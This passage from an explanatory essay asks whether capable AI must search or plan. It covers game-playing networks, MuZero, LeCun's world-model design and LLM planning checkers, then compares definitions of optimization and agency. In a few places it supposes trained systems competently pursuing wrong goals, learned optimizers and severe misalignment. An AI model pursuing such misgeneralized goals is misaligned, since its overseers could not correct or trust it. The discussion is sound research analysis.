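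Even so, the strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their computer-chess ratings in April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, which are not on the same scale as Lichess ratings. Ruoss and colleagues could not fully match Stockfish and did not know whether larger networks would. They also called their models too slow for practical use and expected them to do badly in computer tournaments that limit computation. Their network replaced a great deal of search, but without the saving in computation that is supposed to make heuristics attractive.

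### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of extra training can replace. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions during training, and had them play one another in matches of 1,024 games. He also varied the size of their search trees from 1 position to 512.

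On the 9×9 board, ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much computation at play, with no loss of strength. A player with 100 times the training could therefore play equally well with about 1/225 of the computation per move. This trade-off held until the search tree contained only one position, when the player chose moves from the network's output without searching ahead.

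Whether this saves computation overall depends on how much the system plays. Let *T* be the computation used in the original training and *P* the total used in all later play. Ten times the training changes the total from *T* + *P* to 10*T* + *P*/15, which is lower only if *P* is more than about 9.6 times *T*. The extra training therefore saves computation for a system that millions of people use every day, but not for one that has to solve a few very hard problems. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. He explained the difference by noting that search at play has to improve the answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for all of them.

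The 9×9 board is small enough for Jones's best players to match a program that plays perfectly. The training needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. If that continued, storing the results of search for a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times (7⁴) as much training as for a 9×9 board.

On that larger board, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no tree search. With search added, the network won between 81.1% and 99.6% of games against itself without search. But it lost every game to a symbolic heuristic that the project had evolved, both when neither side searched and when both did. Search greatly improved the network's play but did not make up for its weaker learned heuristics.

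### Search moved into training

Most of these networks learned from the output of a search. Every estimate that Ruoss and colleagues used came from a Stockfish search, and AlphaZero, Leela and Jones's players learned from moves chosen by tree search. These results show that search can move from play to training, but not that a network could become as strong without search at any stage.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested where search makes a difference in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict the results of its moves instead of using rules supplied by programmers. MuZero can use search in three ways: to calculate what the network should learn, to choose moves while it gathers experience, and to choose moves after training. The researchers switched these uses of search on and off in eight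 tasks, including 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They measured performance on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for full MuZero.

| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, with one-step look-ahead for learning | 46.7% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Calculating what to learn | 68.5% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
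| Both uses in training, and after training | 100% |

Switching off search after training lowered scores by about 10 points, and switching it off during training as well lowered them by another 44. In most tasks, the network could do without search once it had learned from it. Search after training remained crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a two-part pendulum. The search used in training could often be quite simple. Looking only two moves ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

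Some networks perform fairly well without any tree search in their training. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model, solved 66.5% of the chess puzzles in the test by Ruoss and colleagues. However, the people whose games were in its training data had planned their moves, so it learned indirectly from human search. The same objection applies to AlphaStar, which learned partly from human games.

A model's learned skill can somewhat exceed that of its source. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, cite a transformer that learned from human games and played better than any single player in its data, because averaging over many players removes their individual mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues nevertheless considered a network like theirs unlikely to play much better than the engine it learned from.

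This objection doesn't contradict Vendrov and Shah's claim, which is about the finished network. It is a stronger objection to the view that stored skill could take AI to abilities that no person or program has yet. The network would then need another source of good answers to learn from, and AlphaZero got them from repeated search.

### Positions unlike those in training

If networks only store answers, they should do worst in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer to name Stockfish's preferred move directly. They excluded positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens, from the training data, then tested the model on positions of that kind.

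On puzzles, the network chose Stockfish's move 67.7% of the time in the unfamiliar positions and 70.5% in familiar ones. The gap was much larger in ordinary game positions, where it chose Stockfish's move 30.5% of the time on boards with extra pieces and 56.3% on familiar boards. On the most extreme boards, which had up to 15 white knights, its moves were still legal 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's choice only 2.0% of the time. Its knowledge of the rules carried over to strange boards much better than its strategy did.

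Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games of Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, against five weakened versions of Stockfish, from level 0 to level 4. In standard chess the network ranked between levels 2 and 3, but in Chess960 it fell below level 1. On Lichess, however, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, while human opponents also lose the benefit of memorized openings.

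The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing them all. This is weaker evidence against stored skill because the network's input included no information that Black's goal had changed. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, so the experimenters had to use a version with the variant's rules built in.

These results support the claim that search generalizes better, but Stockfish has advantages that a learned search might lack. It has the exact rules, and its judgement of positions remains usable when the pieces start on different squares. Hamrick and colleagues studied MuZero, which had to learn both. They trained it on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man, then tested it on new ones. Searching with its learned predictions helped very slightly up to 125 rounds of search per move, but more search made play worse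 as errors built up over longer imagined sequences. Searching with an exact simulator helped more, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

In another test, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which does not use the network's suggestions about which moves to try. Performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. They think the network's value estimates were unreliable for moves it rarely makes, so examining more of those moves led to worse choices. This fits the forum objection that search generalizes only as well as the judgements it relies on. If those judgements already generalize well, the network may not need the search.

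### A wrong goal without any search

A maze agent can end up at the wrong object simply by heading towards red, and the researcher Matthew Barnett has argued more generally that a model can competently pursue the wrong end without any internal search. If so, people can worry about what a network's actions achieve without first settling how it chooses them. For example, if the rules of chess changed so that players won by losing all their pieces, a network trained on the ordinary game would still skilfully capture material and defend its king, even if it consisted entirely of heuristics, just as an engine searching for checkmate would.

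Search could still affect how serious such mistakes become. Vendrov wrote that very capable systems of either kind could be lethal, but his intuition was that a searching system is more likely to fail catastrophically in new conditions than an equally capable system that relies on heuristics. Millidge expects amortized systems to stay closer to their past behaviour than direct optimizers, which can depart from it without limit if they have enough computing power.

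Whether a system uses search also affects how it can be corrected. A programmer can correct a chess engine that searches by changing its test for a win and the scores it gives to positions. In a network made of heuristics, a preference for capturing pieces may be spread over thousands of separate responses, with no single goal to find and replace.

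## The case that planning is needed but can sit outside the trained network

Even if a generally capable system has to plan, it may not have to learn how to plan through training, because programmers could write the planning procedure themselves. AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search procedure, which uses a trained network to evaluate positions. Some researchers want to extend this design to the physical world and everyday tasks, where nobody can write down the rules and the system has to learn to predict the results of its actions.

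### LeCun's architecture

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made one of the most detailed proposals of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He asks how an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems need far more training. He suggests that people already have a world model when they start. A car trained by reinforcement learning may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast makes it skid, while a person can predict the skid from what they know about moving objects.

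His agent has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. The world model uses that estimate and a proposed action to predict the next state, in an abstract form that leaves out irrelevant detail. The cost module gives each state a single number, higher for states that are worse for the agent. Designers fix one part of this module, the intrinsic cost, which covers basic drives such as avoiding damage and keeping the battery charged. The other part, the critic, learns to predict how much intrinsic cost a state will lead to later. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, an actor proposes actions, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

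To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module scores the predictions. If *s*[*t*] is the predicted state at step *t* and *C* its cost, the actor looks for the sequence with the lowest total

*F* = *C*(*s*[1]) + *C*(*s*[2]) + … + *C*(*s*[*T*])

Suppose a car is nearing a bend and its controller compares two plans over three steps. If the car holds its speed, the predicted penalties are 0, 0 and 9, because it skids at the third step. If it brakes, they are 1, 1 and 0. The totals are 9 and 2, so the controller chooses to brake. It carries out only the first action or first few, checks the result and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have long used it with hand-written equations. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the function that assigns penalties.

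The actor can use calculus to work out how a small change to each action would change the total cost, then improve the whole sequence bit by bit, much as gradient descent improves weights. When the actions are separate options, like moves in a game, it can use tree search.

Planning occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a policy network that learns to copy the planner's choices, a process he calls amortized inference. With practice, this network can act without the planner or give it a good initial plan, so his agent also comes to rely on stored skill for familiar tasks.

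LeCun argues that designers can write an objective more easily than a complete behaviour, and that an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. Designers also know where the objective is, which they wouldn't if training had produced the search. But according to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a deep network trained with gradient descent. If the critic underestimates the cost of a state, it can send the planner towards that state, and a configurator that sets subgoals does some of the planning inside a trained network.

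### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build systems based on world models. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports an interview in which LeCun called predicting the consequences of actions "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable." The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models are becoming really good at generating code but will not lead to human-level intelligence.

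LeCun gave his reason in Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald story. He said language models do well at programming and mathematics because those tasks involve predictable sequences, but most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He again used driving as his example, saying that nobody has yet built a fully self-driving car.

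Researchers have built smaller systems along these lines, using a type of world model that LeCun proposed, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts an abstract description of the next state instead of every pixel. In the version that *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) analyses, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

‖*ẑ*_T − *z*_g‖²

where *ẑ*_T is the predicted description of the final state and *z*_g the description of the goal. This is much simpler than LeCun's cost module, because someone has to supply the goal each time.

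*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier systems "promising yet still limited." A newer system, *LeWAM* (2026), is a single model trained both to act directly and to support planning by predicting the results of sampled actions. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that this planning improved average performance across its tasks but was slow, and it leaves real-world data for future work. These systems are still far from the general agent that LeCun describes.

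### A planner like the brain's

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a similar division of labour for a different reason. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he treats the human brain as a kind of model-based reinforcement learning agent, which learns a world model and uses it to choose actions it expects to bring reward. Roughly, one part of the brain proposes a thought, such as getting up to fetch a coat. Other parts, which have learned from experience, predict what the thought would lead to, and older, largely innate circuits use those predictions to judge it. If the thought is judged promising, it persists and may lead to action. Otherwise, another thought replaces it.

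If programmers built an AI like this, they would write the loop that proposes and judges plans, and training would fill in the world model and the judgements. In the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues describe, training has to find that loop too. Their 2019 paper therefore compares evolution to the training process and the human brain to the optimizer it produced, whereas Byrnes compares the genome to source code that programmers write and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run.

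The accounts also differ on where a wrong goal might lie. In the maze where every training door is red, an agent of Byrnes's kind would have a planner that its programmers understand, but it might have learned to value redness instead of doors. Writing the planner by hand would not prevent this, but researchers would know to look in the learned values, without first having to find out whether the network contains a search.

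If Byrnes has described the brain correctly, it is evidence that this design can produce general intelligence, but not that general intelligence requires this design. Neuroscientists could dispute his description.

### Language models with outside checkers

Another proposal is to have the language model suggest plans and other programs judge them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, tested six language models on Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks in a required arrangement. The best, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59.3% of 600 problems without being shown an example. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, it solved none. Disguising names doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, so they concluded that the models were mostly retrieving plans they had seen rather than working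 them out.

In their scheme, the language model proposes a complete plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check whether each action is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and preference, and may themselves be language models. A controller collects the objections into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until every hard critic accepts the plan. The feedback can range from "try again" to a list of errors with suggested repairs.

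A plan that passes is correct if the checker has a correct model of the task. But the loop can't succeed unless the language model suggests a plan that works. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the checker, success reached 82% in Blocks World and 70% in a logistics task, but only about 10% in the disguised Blocks World, where the checker was just as reliable but the suggestions were worse. This fits Shah's point that the heuristics proposing the options do most of the selection.

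Someone also has to supply the checker. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to criticise its own answers to a graph-colouring puzzle, its performance fell because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a conventional planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on any problem it can solve. They think their scheme has the advantage on problems that nobody has stated formally, where a language model can suggest plans and help people write the checkers.

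### Planning outside and inside the same network

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, compared two ways of adding search to one network. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion weights on text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, it can list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and write out the position that results from a move, so it serves as both world model and evaluator.

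For external planning, the researchers put a hand-written Monte Carlo tree search around the network. In every game except Hex, the search used the network instead of a rules program to work out the position each move would produce. If the network's answer was badly formed, the search gave that branch a value of minus infinity and avoided it. The table gives ratings by number of simulations, each of which is one walk down the tree. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

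| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1367 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| 500 | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 1561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 1602 | – | – |

In chess, 2,000 simulations added 340 points. On a scale tied to published computer-chess ratings, the network's rating rose from 2923 to 3209, though it would be too slow to play at the fast time limits used for those ratings. The table somewhat overstates the gains in Connect Four and Hex because, in those games, the network without search used a cruder method of interpreting its estimates. In chess, that method lowered its rating by 50 points.

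For internal planning, the network writes out the search itself. The researchers built trees of possible moves, used Stockfish to score the positions, and turned each tree into a line of text. They trained the network further on a mixture in which these examples made up 40%. The prompt sets how many moves the network considers and how far ahead it looks, and the network writes the tree and its final choice in one response. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 sampled positions. In one position, the network initially rated a non-winning move highest, then searched one step further along three lines and found the only winning move.

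Playing strength rose as the written search trees grew, up to four moves wide and two deep. The main text shows this gain in a chart but gives no figures to compare with those for external search. The conditions also differed, because the researchers stopped the internal-search games once either side had a decisive lead. The experiment therefore shows that both internal and external search help, but not which works better.

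It also separates where a search runs from who designed it. The internal search counts as within the model on the wide reading, because the network carries it out in text. But the network learned it from worked examples of a procedure that people chose, so the result does not show that training would have produced such a search by itself.

### Whether a designed planner makes a learned one unnecessary

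Hubinger and colleagues did not test their suggestion that a hand-written search reduces the benefit of a learned one, and their own model of a fixed training budget supports it only in part. If a written search adds *h* bits of selection in every situation, each situation receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* + *h*

bits. Since *h* does not depend on *x*, the amount of learned search that makes the total largest stays the same. The written search reduces the pressure only if it duplicates what the learned one would do, or if the task needs no more than a certain amount of selection. Take the earlier example with 20 situations, where stored responses alone supply 5 bits and learned search supplies 10. If the task needs 12 bits, a written search of 8 bits brings the stored responses to 13, and a learned search adds nothing useful. If it needs 20, the stored responses still fall short, and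 learning to search brings the total up to 18.

A written planner can even encourage the network to learn to search. AlphaZero's network learns to predict the moves that its tree search will favour, and LeCun's policy network likewise learns to copy its planner. If the best way to predict the result of a search is to carry out a small one, training may produce a network that does so. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network, which learned from a tree search. This finding doesn't refute the suggestion, because nobody knows how much look-ahead the same network would have learned without the tree search. But programmers can't assume that a network does no search just because they have built a search around it.

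### Models that succeed without a designed planner

Kambhampati and colleagues reported in 2024 that asking models to reason step by step did little to improve their planning. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought before answering, and these models have become very strong at programming and mathematics without a hand-written tree search or cost module. LeCun himself now acknowledges their skill in both. The models' success is strong evidence against the broad claim that programmers must design the planner, but much weaker evidence against the claim that planning is needed, because a model may plan in its written reasoning.

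Outside checkers are still used, however. Programs can run code against tests and verify formal proofs, and developers use these checks to decide which answers to reward in training. Kambhampati and colleagues had already observed that a simulator used in reinforcement learning acts as a critic, even when researchers don't call it one. So the success of these models in fields with good automatic checks fits part of their argument, although it counts against their claim that language models cannot plan by themselves.

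LeCun's narrower claim is about the physical world, where such checks are scarcer and mistakes have worse consequences, so success at programming does not test it directly. A robot that could reliably do unfamiliar household jobs without a designed planner would be strong evidence against this claim. His own approach is also unproven, because JEPA planners have not yet been shown to handle a wide range of real tasks at a useful speed.

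## Why optimization, search and agency are hard to define

If a robot could handle unfamiliar household jobs without a designed planner, researchers could still disagree about whether it had learned to search. Some would require an internal process that compares many possible actions, while others would accept any process that turns a new goal into a workable plan. "Optimization" and "agent" are similarly ambiguous, so people who seem to disagree about networks are sometimes just using these words differently.

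Five simple cases make it easier to compare the definitions:

- A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle.
- A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is colder than a set temperature.
- A maze table lists the best move for every pair of position and goal in one maze.
- A* (pronounced "A star") is a search method that always extends the route with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. It finds a shortest route as long as the estimates are never too high.
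- Gauss–Jordan elimination solves linear equations by combining them until each unknown stands alone. Given *x* + *y* = 5 and *x* − *y* = 1, adding the equations gives 2*x* = 6, so *x* is 3 and *y* is 2. The method never tries out a pair of values to see whether it works.

### Optimization as hitting a small target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimization by the size of the target that a process hits. One ranks all possible outcomes by preference, then counts those at least as good as the outcome that occurred. The score is

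bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possibilities therefore scores 10 bits. Suppose a walker passes ten junctions with two choices at each, and only one of the 1,024 sequences of turns leads to the goal. The walker scores 10 bits for reaching it, whether the moves came from a lookup table or from A*. Gauss–Jordan elimination also scores 10 bits if *x* and *y* could each have been any whole number from 0 to 31, because only one of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs solves the equations. A thermostat that holds a room in one of 16 equally likely temperature bands scores 4 bits.

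These scores depend on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The walker scores 10 bits if the default is to turn at random, but only 1 bit if the default is to follow a good rule of thumb that succeeds half the time. Yudkowsky thought that people judge AI in a similar way. They take solutions that are obvious to humans for granted, so a program that finds one seems to have achieved nothing.

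A high score also means little unless one knows the preferences in advance. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so it scores 30 bits if someone claims that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. *Defining optimization* calls this the problem of trivial targets. It says the problem isn't a serious threat to definitions of optimization, but that a good definition should deal with it.

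Any outcome can be called the goal of the process that produced it, so Yudkowsky asked whether positing a goal shortens the description of what happens. For 30 coin flips, naming the sequence the coin supposedly wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips, so the goal explains nothing. He added that there must be no better description that doesn't mention optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we can describe that fully without saying that the coin wants to land heads.

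A commenter on his post objected to treating a high score as evidence of an optimizer. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence that none is present, even though such an outcome has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising at random.

### The bottle cap and the liver

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) criticizes a common type of definition, under which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap meets this definition, even though it doesn't search for anything. If ten water molecules were each equally likely to end up inside or outside an open bottle, the chance of all ten ending up inside would be 1 in 1,024. A cap keeps all ten inside, so it scores the same 10 bits as the walker in the maze.

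Filan accepted that Yudkowsky's extra condition rules out the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer". He was uneasy about relying on this, since a program could be optimizing even if someone can predict its behaviour from its code. He therefore offered his liver as an example with no such simple description. The liver is complicated, and without it he would die and earn no money, but it would be wrong to say that it is optimizing his bank balance.

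One commenter suggested that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two possible behaviours, and link what it senses to what it does in a way that tends to raise the objective. This definition rules out the cap, which senses nothing, and rules out the liver as an optimizer of bank balances, since it senses blood but not bank balances. However, the commenter admitted that bubbles rising through boiling water might count if they are said to have the "option" of moving another way.

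The same type of definition can also miss real optimizers, as Filan argued in a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapted a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use against the idea that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. For example, suppose a robot tends a garden while a second robot waits to take over if the first one stops. The garden would do just as well without the first robot, so the definition doesn't count it as an optimizer, even though it does all the gardening.

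### Optimization as convergence

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, starting with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusting it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Billiard balls also fail this test of recovering from interference, because moving one during play changes where they all come to rest.

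The bottle cap also fails Flint's definition. The water starts and stays inside the bottle, so there are no fewer target states than starting states, and a molecule moved outside won't return. A room with a thermostat meets the definition, since it returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window. A ball in a valley also meets it, because the ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley. *Defining optimization* lists such cases as "boring optimization" that most definitions include. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A robot designed to get the ball to the bottom could also lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together can recover from more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone.

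Flint's definition applies to a whole system and doesn't require a separate optimizer within it. A tree regrows after losing a branch, though no single part controls the regrowth. For the same reason, he thinks Filan's question about the liver has no answer. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is one of many parts it needs.

A walker with a maze table passes this test because the table still gives the best move if someone carries the walker to another cell. A walker who replans with A* can also cope with a moved wall, once someone corrects the map. By this definition, the two differ only in how much disturbance they can handle. Replacing the goal cell redirects either walker, but no tiny change will send the ball to a different part of the valley.

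Gauss–Jordan elimination gives exact answers but fails Flint's test for optimization, which requires a system to tend back toward its target after a disturbance. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, the method returns x = 3 and y = 2. If someone changes the 5 to a 7 before the equations are combined, it returns 4 and 3, with no tendency to go back to 3 and 2. The test therefore excludes a procedure that calculates the best answer directly, unless something around it repeats the calculation from fresh information.

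This matters for neural networks because a forward pass is a single calculation. Flint says a network that identifies faces in images is an AI system but not an optimizing system. A similar network could choose a walker's moves in a maze, and the walker, maze and network together would count as an optimizing system by his definition, even if the network contained only stored responses. So recovery from disturbances doesn't show whether an AI system's network searches.

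### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that people use "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. A selection process generates candidates, evaluates them, and outputs the best. Trying a poor candidate only uses computation, because only the final choice matters. A controller takes one path through the world, and every step has consequences. His standard example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try several courses and then choose the best.

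A thermostat is a controller. A bottle cap barely counts as one, because it has no meaningful way to sense or act. Someone who follows a maze table acts as a controller, although a selection process may have filled in the table earlier. A* selects among routes on a map, and a walker who uses it is a controller with a selection process inside. Demski describes chess programs the same way, and says that putting a search inside is the best known way to build a very powerful controller.

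The two kinds of process can give different results when the map is wrong. Suppose A* finds the shortest route on an old map, but a new wall blocks that route. A* has worked perfectly as a selector, because no route on its map is shorter, but a walker who follows the route won't arrive. Demski therefore compares the distinction to the one between a map and the territory it represents.

Gauss–Jordan elimination doesn't fit well as either selection or control, but it resembles control in one respect that Demski discusses. If checking a candidate took infinite resources, a selector could no longer filter candidates and would have to produce one good answer from the information it had about the objective. Gauss–Jordan elimination does this by manipulating the equations directly.

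Demski tried several ways to draw a sharp line between selection and control and found exceptions to each. For instance, he considered defining selection as a process in which only the end result matters, but natural selection works on organisms that live or die along the way. A clever search also contains some control, since each check uses computing time and the search has to choose what to check next. He concluded that the terms might describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and said he was still somewhat confused.

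Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer covers only selection. Demski pointed out how much this leaves out, though he didn't call it a mistake. A guided missile might use a simple world model to predict where its target will be, then calculate its course with a formula. It would have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though it would calculate how to reach an objective represented in its model. Demski thought such a controller might produce severe misalignment, though not through explicitly planned betrayal.

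### Two meanings of "search"

In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov and Wentworth found they had been using "search" to mean different things. Vendrov meant comparing many candidates, and he had taken Wentworth's prediction that training would produce an "explicit search process" to mean this kind of search.

Wentworth replied that he meant his general-purpose search, which turns any goal from a broad class into a plan. He called listing actions and checking their consequences "brute force search". He argued that gradient descent does better because its power comes almost entirely from calculating which direction leads downhill, rather than from checking individual points. He added that people working on hard problems mostly think about subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and spend little time on complete solutions.

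Vendrov agreed that people evaluate few candidates, but he concluded that human problem-solving is "not very search-like". A* and gradient descent typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, while a person might evaluate a few dozen. He also thought it strange to call Gauss–Jordan elimination a search, as Wentworth's definition seemed to require. Another commenter objected that the definition seemed to cover look-up tables and every other way of solving problems. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods that work only on a small number of problems.

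That answer depends heavily on what counts as a small number, as the maze table shows. The table gives a route for any of 9,900 pairs of position and goal, but only in one maze. The thermostat can be set to a range of target temperatures but does nothing else.

The table below applies the definitions to all five cases. Flint, Demski and Vendrov gave some of these verdicts themselves, and the others follow from their definitions.

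| Case | Bits in the examples | Converges despite disturbance (Flint) | Kind of process (Demski) | Compares many candidates (Vendrov) | Plans for a broad class of goals (Wentworth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | 10 | No | Neither | No | No |
| Thermostat | 4 | Yes | Control | No | No |
| Maze table, in use | 10 | Yes, until a wall moves | Control | No | Only in one maze |
| A* | 10 | Yes, if the walker replans | Selection | Yes | Yes, for finding routes |
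| Gauss–Jordan elimination | 10 | No | Closer to control | No | Only for linear equations |

What each side can use as evidence depends on whether search has Vendrov's or Wentworth's meaning. People do rather little search if it means comparing many candidates, so in that sense human intelligence doesn't show that capable AI needs to search. But they are the best example of search if it means planning for a wide range of goals. The argument that search wastes computation also applies much more clearly to comparing candidates than to planning in general.

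Researchers would also have to look for different things inside a network under each definition. To test for search in Vendrov's sense, they could change the network's representations of candidate routes and see whether its move changes to match. To test for search in Wentworth's sense, they would look for a representation of the goal. If they replaced it with a new goal, the network should pursue that goal competently, even if they never found a list of options.

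The two meanings also lead to different expectations about extra computing time. A process that compares candidates can usually improve its answer by checking more of them, while Gauss–Jordan elimination gains nothing from extra time once it has finished.

A system can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained compares about 30 moves before choosing one, so it does a small amount of search in Vendrov's sense. But it can't accept a new objective, such as losing all its pieces, so it doesn't search in Wentworth's sense. A language model might write a good plan for almost any request without comparing alternatives, and would then search only in Wentworth's sense.

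Vendrov wondered whether the dispute was "just semantics" at high levels of capability, because a perfectly efficient search would never consider a bad option. Whichever meaning they choose, researchers can still ask how many options a real network compares, how much its choices improve as a result, and how unfamiliar a goal can be before its plans fail. Researchers who study planning in game-playing networks and language models use narrower working definitions so that they can test such questions.

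### Agents as systems that a goal helps to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency from the observer's point of view, arguing that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. Someone who knows nothing about wiring can predict a thermostat's behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but an engineer with the wiring diagram doesn't need to suppose this. Yudkowsky made the same point about people, arguing that a powerful enough mind could predict a human brain the way we predict the moving parts of a machine.

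Filan saw this as a defect for safety work. Researchers who have a program's code can in principle calculate its behaviour step by step. If a definition applies only when such a calculation isn't useful, they can't use it to determine whether the program is an optimizer.

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a comparison of probabilities. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes their method as estimating how likely it is that an observed system is an agent with a goal rather than "just a device". The method treats simpler goals as more likely before observing the system, and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random.

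For example, suppose a walker passes ten junctions, each with two ways to go, and turns towards a red object at all but the last. An agent that heads for red 90% of the time would produce this sequence with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. A device that turns at random would produce it with probability 1/1,024, which is about 40 times smaller. An observer who initially thought the device ten times as likely as the agent should now put the odds at about 4 to 1 in favour of the agent. But suppose all ten turns were also to the left. A device that always turns left would produce the sequence with certainty and so fit it better than the agent does, which means the result depends on which devices the observer considers.

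### Whether a system would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes what it describes as the first formal causal definition of agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper uses this definition to derive a procedure for discovering agents from data.

Applying the test to a thermostat means considering what would happen if its switch turned on a cooler instead of a heater. An ordinary thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder, so by itself it fails. An engineer who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat to switch on when the room was too warm, so the engineer passes, as does the larger system of engineer and thermostat.

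Trained networks raise the same issue. Suppose someone reverses the controls in a maze, so that "north" moves the walker south. A finished table keeps giving the old moves, but continued training under the new controls would reverse them, so the table and its training process together adapt. A planner that learns from experience what its actions do could adapt without retraining, because its search would use the corrected predictions.

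This test comes closer than a count of bits to distinguishing stored skill from planning. It still doesn't identify search, because a network might store one response for normal controls, another for reversed ones, and a rule for switching between them. MacDermott and colleagues also note that someone has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them, and that the test gives only a yes or a no.

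### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that comes in degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. A utility function *U* represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The measure is

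MEG = maxₘ E[ Σₜ ( ln *m*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − ln(1/*k*ₜ) ) ]

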